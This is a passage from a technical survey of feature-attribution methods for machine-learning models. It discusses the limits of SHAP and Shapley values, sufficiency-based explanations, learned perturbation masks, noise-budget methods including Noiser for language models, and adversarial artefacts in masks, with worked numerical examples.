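Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Under these premises, there is a rising model and a falling model with identical scores, so any rule based only on the scores returns "rising" with the same probability p for both. The rule is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. Its guaranteed accuracies on rising and falling models therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

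### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that every attribution method fails, although the paper's title could suggest it. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a general impossibility result cannot be proved, since most methods describe a linear model correctly. They prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, can always distinguish a feature with a noticeable local effect from one with almost none if the neighbourhood is small enough. Their results for SHAP cover marginal replacement, and they leave conditional replacement to future work. *VARSHAP* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP's dependence on the model's behaviour far from the input and proposes a local score based on variance.

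The theorem also concerns the worst case. Real models, such as a bank's credit model, are not chosen to make SHAP fail, so the scores might still be informative about most of them. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this first on a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions. For example, with n = 2 and a = 1, the slope is 1, but the score is −0.6 if the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.6.

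They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. The first task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. The second was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network.

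SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were close to chance. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the image results are weak evidence about larger regions. The tabular results are stronger evidence, although the questions were about small changes, which favoured the local methods.

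Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model on altered inputs chosen to test it directly. Suppose the task is to test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, and the output can never change by more than the input does. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect from a 5% change with over 90% probability, without false alarms. For a single pixel, a dozen runs would be enough. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features that change together, so direct testing is better for checking a specific suspicion than for an open search.

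### Credit for a feature that makes no difference

A second objection is that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of features that guarantees the prediction but would not if any feature were removed.

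One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1. The output is x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0, so the input (1, 0, 1) gives 0. The only minimal set of features whose values guarantee this output is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so x₃ is irrelevant for this input.

To calculate the Shapley value of x₃, we fix some features at their actual values and average the output over all values of the rest. The table shows how much the average changes when we also fix x₃ = 1.

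| Features already fixed | Average output | Average after fixing x₃ | Change | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. All of it comes from the rows in which x₁ is free, because x₁ is then 0 half the time, and x₃ determines the output when x₁ is 0.

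The opposite problem occurs at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so x₁ is relevant. But fixing x₁ raises the average output by 1/4 when only x₂ is fixed, lowers it by 1/4 when only x₃ is fixed, and otherwise changes nothing. The two changes cancel, so the Shapley value of x₁ is zero.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score for at least one of the 16 inputs. By the same count, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.72% of the functions and had the largest score in 1.90%. Out of about a million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1,664, or 0.16%.

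*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) notes that most of the examples have only one minimal sufficient set, which is then also the smallest, so the result for those examples holds even if users count only the smallest sufficient sets as explanations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that irrelevance is a strict condition, since an irrelevant feature is also absent from every minimal set of features whose change would alter the prediction.

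The score of 1/8 is still consistent with all the Shapley axioms. The dummy axiom does not require a score of zero here, because x₃ affects the output when x₁ is 0. If we know nothing else about the input, learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4. The score partly reflects that increase, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a contribution to this particular output of 0.

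### Changing the value function

The Shapley formula divides credit among features using the values that a function v assigns to each set of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the theorem singling out Shapley values takes v as given, so it cannot justify any particular choice of v. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva now attribute the fault to SHAP's choice of v, which uses average outputs, rather than to the Shapley formula.

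In one example, a model has two binary features and outputs 1 whenever the first is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output of 1, so changing the second has no effect. Yet the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1/4, which is the whole difference between the output and its average of 3/4.

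Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that use a value function based on sufficiency. In the simplest version, a set of features has value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. For the three-feature function at (1, 0, 1), the Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. At (1, 1, 1), they become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so x₁ no longer scores zero. For models with numerical outputs, the user also has to choose how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction.

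The simple version of this correction always divides a total of 1 among the features and never gives a negative score, so it does not show how much a feature changed the output or in which direction. Such scores can also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero for every irrelevant feature and no others therefore cannot be quick to compute for all of these circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

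Membership of a sufficient set is also only one notion of importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises attribution methods for giving credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise and a second measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so changing the second reading changes the output. The second sensor should have a nonzero score if the standard is relevance, but a score of zero if the standard is association with the signal. No attribution can meet both standards, so users have to decide whether they are asking about the model's calculation or the relationships in the data.

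### Errors that more samples reduce

The examples so far use exact scores, which more computing time would not change. SHAP's sampling adds a separate source of error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs to small decision trees, and SHAP ordered every pair of features correctly for only 3.53% of the inputs. Some of the mistakes may involve features with nearly equal scores.

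Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) provide a clearer case of estimation error in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The units send all-or-nothing pulses, and each connection has a weight of 0 or 1, or in some networks −1, 0 or 1. Some pixels had only zero-weight connections to the hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. They called a pixel relevant according to SHAP if the absolute value of its score exceeded a fixed threshold, and wrongly relevant if it also had only zero-weight connections. The percentages in the table are shares of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant.

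| Samples | Wrongly relevant | Mean computation time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 seconds |

The exact Shapley value of a disconnected pixel is zero, unless conditional replacement credits the pixel for its correlation with others. The decline with larger samples also points to estimation error. By contrast, the exact score of x₃ in the earlier example is 1/8, and a larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to that value. The percentages also depend on the threshold, since a higher one would exclude more of the small accidental scores.

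Kar and colleagues' method uses logical proof to search for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, which can never include a disconnected pixel. But its explanations contained on average between 98 and 437 of the 784 pixels, depending on the network, and even the faster version of the search took between three minutes and an hour.

### Measuring what the sum leaves out

Exact scores can hide an effect because a feature's contributions to different sets cancel. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, describe an admissions model that uses only gender g and department d, each coded as −1 or 1:

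f = g + d − 2dg

The model admits an applicant if f is positive. A woman (g = 1) who applies to department 1 gets f = 0 and is rejected, while a man (g = −1) who applies there gets f = 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero and are independent, fixing the woman's gender first raises the expected output by 1, and fixing it after the department lowers the expected output by 1. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so her gender gets a score of zero even though changing it would change the decision.

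Kumar and colleagues found a similar cancellation in a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one input, fixing the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown but lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known. The average of these two effects, −0.04, makes light look almost unimportant.

To remedy this, they report a residual with each score. For feature i, they look for a function of sets that changes by i's actual contribution whenever i joins a set and stays the same whenever any other feature joins. Such a function exists only if i contributes the same amount to every set. Otherwise, they use least squares to find the function that comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Shapley value of i is this function's value for the full set minus its value for the empty set, and the remaining errors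 are the residual.

Two functions can give every feature the same additive score but respond differently when a feature changes. For example, in both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, every feature scores 1 at (1, 1, 1) if the features are independent and average zero. But raising x₂ by one unit adds 1 to the first function and 2 to the second. The residuals are all zero for the first function but nonzero for x₂ and x₃ in the second, which shows the user that the scores of those two features depend on an interaction.

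The length of a residual does not show what kind of interaction is present. For OR and AND, which have the same Shapley values, each feature's residual has a length of 1/2. The individual errors have opposite signs, but Kumar and colleagues report only the scaled length in their experiments. Like exact Shapley values, residuals require the output for every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. An image would first have to be divided into a few large regions.

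Interaction scores give more detail by assigning part of the output to groups of features. For a pair, the basic quantity is

v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

For OR and AND, the interaction is the product term that the Shapley value splits between the two features. Reporting it separately shows whether the features are both required (a positive term) or redundant (a negative one). The Shapley–Taylor index, one of several interaction scores, covers groups of up to k features, and its scores still sum to the full change in output.

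The number of scores rises quickly with group size. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to read. Scoring only single features and pairs leaves fewer scores, but the joint effect of a larger group is then divided among its pairs, just as additive scores divide a pair's joint effect between its two features. For the product abc, with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley–Taylor index limited to pairs gives 1/3 to each pair, although no pair has any effect without the third feature.

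Even a complete account of interactions would not reveal the slope of the zigzag function, which has only one feature and so a residual of zero. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that SHAP values can be uninformative about complex functions even without interactions, because the values may be unstable. The paper proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should add a card stating which conclusions it supports. For SHAP, the card presents several explanations with information about their stability. On the zigzag function, scores at neighbouring inputs would reveal the problem, since the score falls from 1.1 at x = 0.9 to 0.9 at x = 1.1. With a fixed baseline, however, this comparison gives the same information as running the model at those two inputs.

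## Output-sensitivity methods: searching for changes that leave the output alone

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for OR and AND, so the scores do not show whether one feature is enough for the output or both are required. Output-sensitivity methods can show this because they look for features that, when fixed, keep the output the same, instead of dividing a total among the features.

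### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Take an input x and a tolerance ε, and let z be any input that can supply replacement values. A set S of features is sufficient if

|f(x with the features outside S taken from z) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every z

and contrastive if

|f(x with the features in S taken from z) − f(x)| > ε for at least one z

For classifiers, *Unifying Formal Explanations* uses the predicted category instead of a numerical tolerance.

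Keeping every feature is always sufficient, so a sufficient set is informative only if it is small. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "small". A subset-minimal set contains no smaller sufficient set, while a cardinally minimal set has the fewest features of all sufficient sets. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a is 1 or if b and c are both 1, and in the input being explained all three are 1. If features outside the set are replaced with zero, {a} and {b, c} are both subset-minimal, but only {a} is cardinally minimal. A user who sees only the smallest set does not learn that b and c are also sufficient.

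For OR and AND at (1, 1), zero is again the only replacement, and the tolerance is below 1. Keeping only a leaves OR at 1 but reduces AND to 0.

| Function | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| OR | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| AND | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |

The two rows mirror each other because a contrastive set must share a feature with every sufficient set. If it shared none with some sufficient set, we could change the contrastive set while keeping that sufficient set fixed, and the output could not change. For OR, {a} and {b} are each sufficient, so a contrastive set must contain both a and b.

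The table distinguishes the two functions only because it lists every minimal set. A search that stops at the first minimal set may return {a} for OR, which makes b look irrelevant even though {b} is also a minimal set.

The words "for every z" also make the definition strict. A single unusual combination of replacement values that changes the prediction disqualifies a set, so sufficient sets can become too large to be useful, as some did in Kar and colleagues' search. A common remedy is to require only that the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ.

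### Allowing some error on average

Macdonald and colleagues relax the definition by limiting the average of half the squared error under random replacement. They borrow the term "rate-distortion" from lossy compression theory, which studies how short a description can be for a given loss of accuracy. Here the rate is the number of features kept, and the distortion is this average error.

If we replace the removed features of OR and AND with 0 or 1 at random, the distortion is:

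| Features kept | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, OR needs one feature and AND needs both. With a tolerance of 0.2, AND still needs both, but OR needs none, because three of the four random fillings contain at least one 1. An empty set therefore means that typical replacements produce nearly the same output, not that the features have no effect.

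For a model that only outputs 0 or 1, this limit is equivalent to a limit on the probability that the output changes. Each changed output contributes 1/2 to the average, so a tolerance of 0.05 means that the output must stay the same for at least 90% of the fillings.

The distortion has two parts:

distortion = ½ · (f(x) − average output)² + ½ · (variance of the output)

If we keep a in AND, the average output is 1/2 and its variance is 1/4, so each part contributes 0.125. A set can therefore fail if the outputs for individual fillings vary widely, even when their average is exactly right.

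Keeping an extra feature can also increase the distortion, so search methods can't rely on a larger set being safer. In the earlier three-feature model at the input (1, 0, 1), the share of random fillings that give the wrong output rises from one half when no features are kept to three quarters when only x₃ is kept.

To avoid trying every set, Macdonald and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and removing with a number sᵢ between 0 and 1:

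new value of feature i = sᵢ · (actual value) + (1 − sᵢ) · (random value)

They then use gradient descent to minimise the distortion plus λ times the sum of the sᵢ. To avoid running the network on many random fillings, they pass an estimated mean and variance through it layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed. In this version, the user chooses λ, the penalty for each feature kept, instead of setting the tolerance directly.

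Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) extend the method beyond pixels in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. For instance, masking a sound's frequencies can show whether a musical instrument classifier depends more on the strength of those frequencies or on their phase. The paper also recommends using generative models to produce the replacements, so that the inputs stay realistic.

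Kolek and colleagues stress that the mask values do not add up to the output. The method searches for a group of features that work together, and a mask value of 1 means that a feature is kept, not that it contributed 1 to the output. They consider this an advantage for images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already used gradient descent to find a mask for a photograph. The mask m gives each pixel a value from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete). Deleting a pixel means replacing it with an average colour, with noise, or with a blurred version of the image, and blur is their usual choice. They propose two objectives, where f is the score of the chosen category:

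Deletion: minimise λ · (amount deleted) + f(masked image)

Preservation: minimise λ · (amount kept) − f(masked image)

Deletion looks for a small contrastive region, and preservation looks for a small sufficient one.

The procedure for deletion has four steps:

1. Start with a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the score almost as much as blurring the whole image does.
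2. Blur the image according to the mask, shift it by a few pixels at random, and run the network.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the mask values and adjust them.
4. Repeat for 300 iterations.

For the classifier GoogLeNet, the method uses a mask of only 28 × 28 values and enlarges it to the size of the image. An extra term penalises ragged masks. The low resolution, the random shifts and this penalty are meant to keep the search away from masks that fool the network with unnatural patterns.

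The mask specifies an edit to the image, so anyone can check it by making that edit. Another attribution method highlighted the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck. Blurring a box there raised the truck probability from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box chosen with the learned mask lowered it sharply.

Fong and Vedaldi describe some of the regions they found, such as the face of a Pekinese dog, as "minimally sufficient". But they found these regions with the deletion objective, which shows that the network fails without the face, not that the face alone is enough. In AND, deleting a changes the output, but a alone is not sufficient to produce it.

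*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally selects fewer pixels than preservation, because destroying the evidence for a category takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. An AND of two features behaves the same way, since removing one feature is enough to change the output, while preserving the output requires both.

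Unlike sets, soft masks can partly keep a feature, which makes them harder to interpret. For OR, keeping only a preserves the output with a penalty of λ. A mask of 1/2 on both features has the same penalty and also preserves the output, because min(1, 1/2 + 1/2) = 1. Intermediate mask values therefore depend on how the network responds to half-deleted features, and they are not probabilities that a feature belongs to the set.

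The same objectives work for other kinds of data. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes DynaMask, a method by Crabbé and van der Schaar that gives the mask a time dimension. DynaMask uses the preservation objective, and one of its replacements blurs each signal over time.

### Fixing the area of the mask

The result of both objectives depends on λ, which weights area against score. Fong and colleagues object that area and score have no common unit, so nobody can say what a particular λ means or compare masks made with different values of it. In their 2019 method, the user fixes the area instead, and the method searches for the mask of that area with the highest score. Repeating the search for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image identifies the smallest of these areas whose mask reaches a chosen score, usually that of the intact photograph.

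To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a sorted list of zeros and ones, in which the share of ones equals the chosen area. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For a four-pixel image and an area of 50%, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), so a mask with the sorted values (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The method gives this penalty a very large weight, which forces the mask to have the right area and pushes its values towards 0 and 1.

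In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring only the 20% that lowered the score most had about the same effect as blurring the whole image. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, enlarging the kept area never lowered the score, up to the size at which the score matched that of the intact image.

Fong and colleagues argue that a single mask of this kind describes many perturbations at once, since no smaller mask reaches the chosen score. This is true by definition, but the computed mask gives only an upper limit on the area needed, because gradient descent can miss a better mask and the search considers only smooth masks and a few mask areas.

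The condition on the score is also one-sided. A mask passes even if it raises the score far above that of the original image, as the porcupine mask began to do. The squared error in the rate-distortion method penalises a rise as much as a fall, so it is better suited to finding what keeps the output unchanged.

### SEAMS and the choice of what to preserve

*What Pixels Are Enough* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) also uses a squared error. Its method, SEAMS, can preserve a category's probability, an internal vector that summarises the image, or the vectors that the network computes for individual patches.

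SEAMS learns one raw number for each pixel. It converts these numbers to positive values, scales them so that their average equals a budget α, and caps them at 1. Because the total is limited, a larger value for one pixel leaves less for the others. Most values end up close to 0 or 1, although no rule forces them to.

The method replaces a deleted pixel with a mixture of two altered copies of the original photograph. One copy is strongly distorted by changes such as warping, flipping and altered colours, and the other is heavily blurred. At the initial budget of 0.25, a fully deleted pixel is 25% the distorted copy and 75% the blurred one. The distorted copy discourages masks that rely on colours or textures still visible through the blur.

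At each step, SEAMS applies random crops, rotations and similar changes A to the mixed image x̃, and minimises

average of ‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + 2α

where g is the output to preserve. It learns the budget together with the mask. This loss has no fixed tolerance, but we can work out the trade-off it makes for a probability. Enlarging the budget by one percentage point costs 0.02, as much as a probability error of 0.14 when the error was previously zero. A budget above one half is never worthwhile, because it costs more than the largest possible squared error, which is 1.

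Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest from neighbouring pixels with added noise. The table shows the average probability of the target category for two transformer-based classifiers.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| DAVE (a gradient method for transformers) | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0% | 49.6% |
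| Fixed-area masks | 23.7% | 26.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The replacement in this test differs from the one in the search, so the result does not depend entirely on SEAMS's own mixture. But the test still measures preservation, which SEAMS optimises and gradient methods do not. A longer search also did worse on the test in one comparison, where the average probability fell from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, which leaves fewer pixels with a meaningful rank.

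They also repeated the search from several random seeds. For class probabilities, two masks for the same network had an overlap of about 0.6 (shared area divided by combined area), while masks for two different networks had an overlap of only 0.13. They conclude that the networks rely on different evidence for the same image. The incomplete overlap between masks for the same network suggests that some pixels in each mask are interchangeable with others, like the two features of OR, although an imperfect search would also reduce the overlap.

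Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a mask is sufficient only together with the blurred mixture that fills the rest of the image. This mixture still shows the coarse layout of the scene, so a mask on a bird's head does not prove that the network would recognise the head on its own.

### How much noise each feature can bear

A mask sorts features into those to keep and those to replace. A noise budget instead sets a separate amount of random noise for each feature, making the amounts as large as possible while keeping the output nearly constant. Features are important if only a little noise can be added to them under this constraint.

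For a linear function, we can derive the answer exactly. Let f = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and add independent bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σᵢ to each feature. The variance of the output is then

w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d²

and we require it to equal e². To measure the total noise we use its entropy, which for bell-shaped noise is the sum of all the log σᵢ plus a constant.

To find the largest entropy, we set the derivative of log σᵢ equal to a multiplier μ times the derivative of wᵢ²σᵢ²:

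1/σᵢ = 2μ · wᵢ²σᵢ, so wᵢ²σᵢ² = 1/(2μ)

The right-hand side is the same for every feature, so each one contributes an equal share, e²/d, of the output's variance. The noise scale is therefore

σᵢ = e / (√d · |wᵢ|)

For f = 3a + b and e = 0.1, this gives 0.024 for a and 0.071 for b. Feature a tolerates a third as much noise because its weight is three times as large. The current values of a and b do not appear in the formula, and neither does a baseline, so the ranking is the same as that of the gradient. (It also depends on the units of measurement in the same way.)

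The method gives every feature some noise because entropy depends on the logarithm of each standard deviation, which falls to minus infinity as the standard deviation approaches zero. The widest-box search of Hara and colleagues adds up the widths themselves, and for this function it gave all the width to b and none to a. Maximising the sum of the standard deviations under our limit on variance would give 0.011 for a and 0.095 for b, a ratio of nine instead of three.

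### Noise limits inside the network

For a deep network, a program has to search for the noise scales. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, do this with gradient descent, but they hold an internal layer steady instead of the final output. If h(x) is the list of values in that layer, they minimise

(average of ‖h(x + noise) − h(x)‖²) / N − λ · (sum of all the log σᵢ)

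where N is the average change in the layer when every pixel receives the same small amount of noise. Dividing by N makes layers with large and small values comparable. A pixel with a high log σᵢ is one whose exact value the layer has mostly discarded.

Ma and colleagues distinguish the noise scale, which shows which pixels the computation depends on, from a second measure, which shows what someone could still infer from the layer. The second measure uses another network to reconstruct the image from the layer. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so the reconstruction may recover a pixel that the layer hardly uses.

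*Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures how much information each layer uses from each input word in four widely used language-processing models. *Verifiability and Predictability* (2019) extends the noise method to networks that process three-dimensional point clouds.

Later work used the method to study knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) starts from the same noise objective. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues extend that study in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022). They divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid and count the cells whose noise entropy is well below the average for the background. In photographs of birds, a VGG-11 network trained from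 scratch had about 26 such cells on the bird and 12 on the background. A VGG-11 trained to imitate the larger VGG-19 had 41 on the bird and 9 on the background.

This count assumes that the background is mostly irrelevant. For the classifier that recognises cars by the highway, the background's entropy would also be low, so the threshold would drop and an auditor using the count could miss the fault they are looking for.

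Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also compare the noise scales with gradients. They rescale two neighbouring layers in opposite directions, which changes the size of the gradients at the layer between them but not the function the network computes. The noise scales stay the same, because the rescaling multiplies the average change and N by the same factor. This gives the noise scales an advantage for comparing layers. The result doesn't count against the ordinary gradient of the output with respect to the input, which also stays the same because it depends only on the function.

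Holding an internal layer steady is also a stricter condition than holding the output steady. If the layer barely moves, the output cannot move much, as long as the rest of the network does not greatly amplify small changes. But the layer may contain details that later layers ignore, and a pixel that affects only those details will look important. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues state the condition for every noisy input, but their loss limits only the average change, and bell-shaped noise occasionally takes very large values.

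The information bottleneck method of *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reverses this arrangement, adding the noise to an internal layer and judging the effect at the output. It replaces each internal value r with

λ · r + (1 − λ) · noise

where the noise has the same mean and variance as r usually has. The method learns a separate λ for each value, and minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the information that passes through, measured in bits. Where λ is 0, only noise passes, and the score is zero bits. The unit gives zero a definite meaning that a gradient of zero lacks, namely that the network could do without that value while the others passed through as learned. In exchange, the scores describe positions in the internal layer, and the method has to map them back onto the image.

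### Noiser: noise limits for language models

A text has no natural equivalent of a slightly darker pixel, but a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can add noise to that. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, use this to explain which earlier tokens led a model to predict the next one. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector n.
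2. For each token, use a binary search to find the largest multiple k of n that can be added to its embedding without changing the model's top prediction.
3. Take the smallest of these limits, k_min.
4. Add k_min · n to one token at a time, and score each token by how much the probability of the original prediction falls.

Noiser repeats this with 10 noise vectors. Suppose three tokens have limits of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. Noiser then adds noise of scale 0.3, the smallest limit, to each token in turn. If the probability falls by 0.02, 0.40 and 0.01, those drops are the tokens' scores. Noiser is therefore a hybrid that uses a limit on the output only to choose the size of the perturbation, then measures a difference in output, as occlusion does.

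The binary search assumes that if some amount of noise changes the prediction, every larger amount does too. This may not hold for a network, so the search can return a limit even when a smaller amount of noise would also change the prediction.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested the method on six language models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. To measure faithfulness, they randomly hid parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score and recorded the effect on the prediction. They report the results on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no better than random scores.

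| Task | Noiser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a known fact | 1.81 | 0.59 (gradient times input) |
| Linking distant words | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| Continuing a biography | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

Noiser scored best on average in all three tasks. However, partly hiding an embedding is closer to adding noise than to deleting a token, so the measure may favour Noiser over occlusion.

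In a second comparison, replacing k_min with the largest limit of any token reduced the average on the known facts from 1.81 to 1.09. But a fixed amount of noise, chosen only from the length of the embedding, averaged 1.72 and did better than k_min on two of the six models. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the noise small, which does not require a search for each input.

The researchers also gave the top-scoring half of the words to another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it to complete the text. It succeeded for 51% of the texts with occlusion's words and 45% with Noiser's. The paper concludes that Noiser surpasses the other methods on this rate, but occlusion had the highest rate in its results. The test shows which words are informative to Llama, which may use them differently from the model under study.

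### How far one feature can move

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) shows what a limit on the output adds for a single feature. At x = 1, the slope is 0.034 and removing x lowers the output by 0.993. With a tolerance of 0.1, we look for the lowest x that keeps the output within 0.1 of its present value:

exp(−5x) = exp(−5) + 0.1, so x ≈ 0.45

The feature x can therefore fall by 0.55 before the output moves too far. If the slope stayed constant, x could fall by almost 3. The removal score shows only that the output moves too far at some point as x falls from 1 to 0.

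| Tolerance | Lowest permitted x | Room to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

There is no limit in the other direction, because the output can rise by only 0.007 however large x becomes. A method that allows different amounts of movement up and down, such as the widest-box search, can show this difference, but a noise budget cannot because bell-shaped noise is symmetric. For this function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.33 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and the same standard deviation applies both where the output soon falls and where it barely changes.

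## Where the search for minimal impact goes wrong

We can solve for the largest change that keeps the output within tolerance when a function has one feature, but for a photograph a program has to search among changes to tens of thousands of pixels. The change it finds may keep the output within tolerance and still be a poor guide to what the network relies on.

### Masks that act as adversarial inputs

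A mask can add a pattern to an image as well as hide part of it. In two examples from Fong and Vedaldi, the pattern added by a deletion mask stopped a classifier from recognising the photograph. One mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the other added sharp marks to the sky without changing the pole in the picture. A camera would almost never produce either image, so the classifier's failures on them reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

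A rough calculation shows why a free search finds such patterns. Suppose deleting any one pixel of a 224 × 224 image changes the category's score by the same tiny amount d, lowering it for half of the pixels and raising it for the other half, with no spatial pattern. Suppose also that the effects of deleting several pixels add together. A search that can choose each pixel separately deletes the 25,088 pixels that lower the score, for a total drop of 25,088d. If the mask has only 28 × 28 values, each value controls a block of 64 pixels, and most of the effects within a block cancel, so the best mask lowers the score by only about 2,500d. The effects don't cancel within an object whose pixels all support the category, so a coarse mask favours objects over scattered pixels.

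A smoothness penalty has a similar effect. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so a scattered pattern incurs a larger penalty than a solid region. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) notes that two research groups found this penalty crucial for avoiding adversarial artefacts. Random jitter moves the image slightly relative to the mask at each step, which spoils patterns that work only in one position. Fixing the mask's area keeps the search from deleting a little of every pixel. Fong and colleagues also replace the smoothness penalty, which a large enough gain in score can outweigh, with a firm limit on how fast the mask can change from one pixel to the next.

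Smooth masks are less precise. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) measured how many artificial edges different masks create. Unrestrained pixel masks created a great many. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues created almost none, but they could not delete much of the irrelevant detail. The paper's own method masks a representation of the image at several scales and directions instead of its pixels. It deleted more of this detail than the smooth masks did and created only slightly more artificial edges.

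### Penalising changes inside the network

The reverse search, for the smallest change that alters the output, is even more prone to this problem because researchers use it to make adversarial examples. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, by Elliott, Law and Russell, considers two reasons why the resulting changes are invisible and miss the object: tiny changes to a very large number of pixels add up, and a network can amplify a change from layer to layer. For example, 16 layers that each made a change 1.5 times as large would together make it about 657 times as large.

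To limit the amplification, they penalise changes inside the network as well as in the image. The search minimises

(margin − T)² + λ′ · (sum of squared changes in the chosen layers) + λ · (squared change in the image)

The margin is the original category's score minus the highest rival score, and T is a negative target, so the first term pushes the network to change its answer. With the layer penalty, the changes became concentrated on the object.

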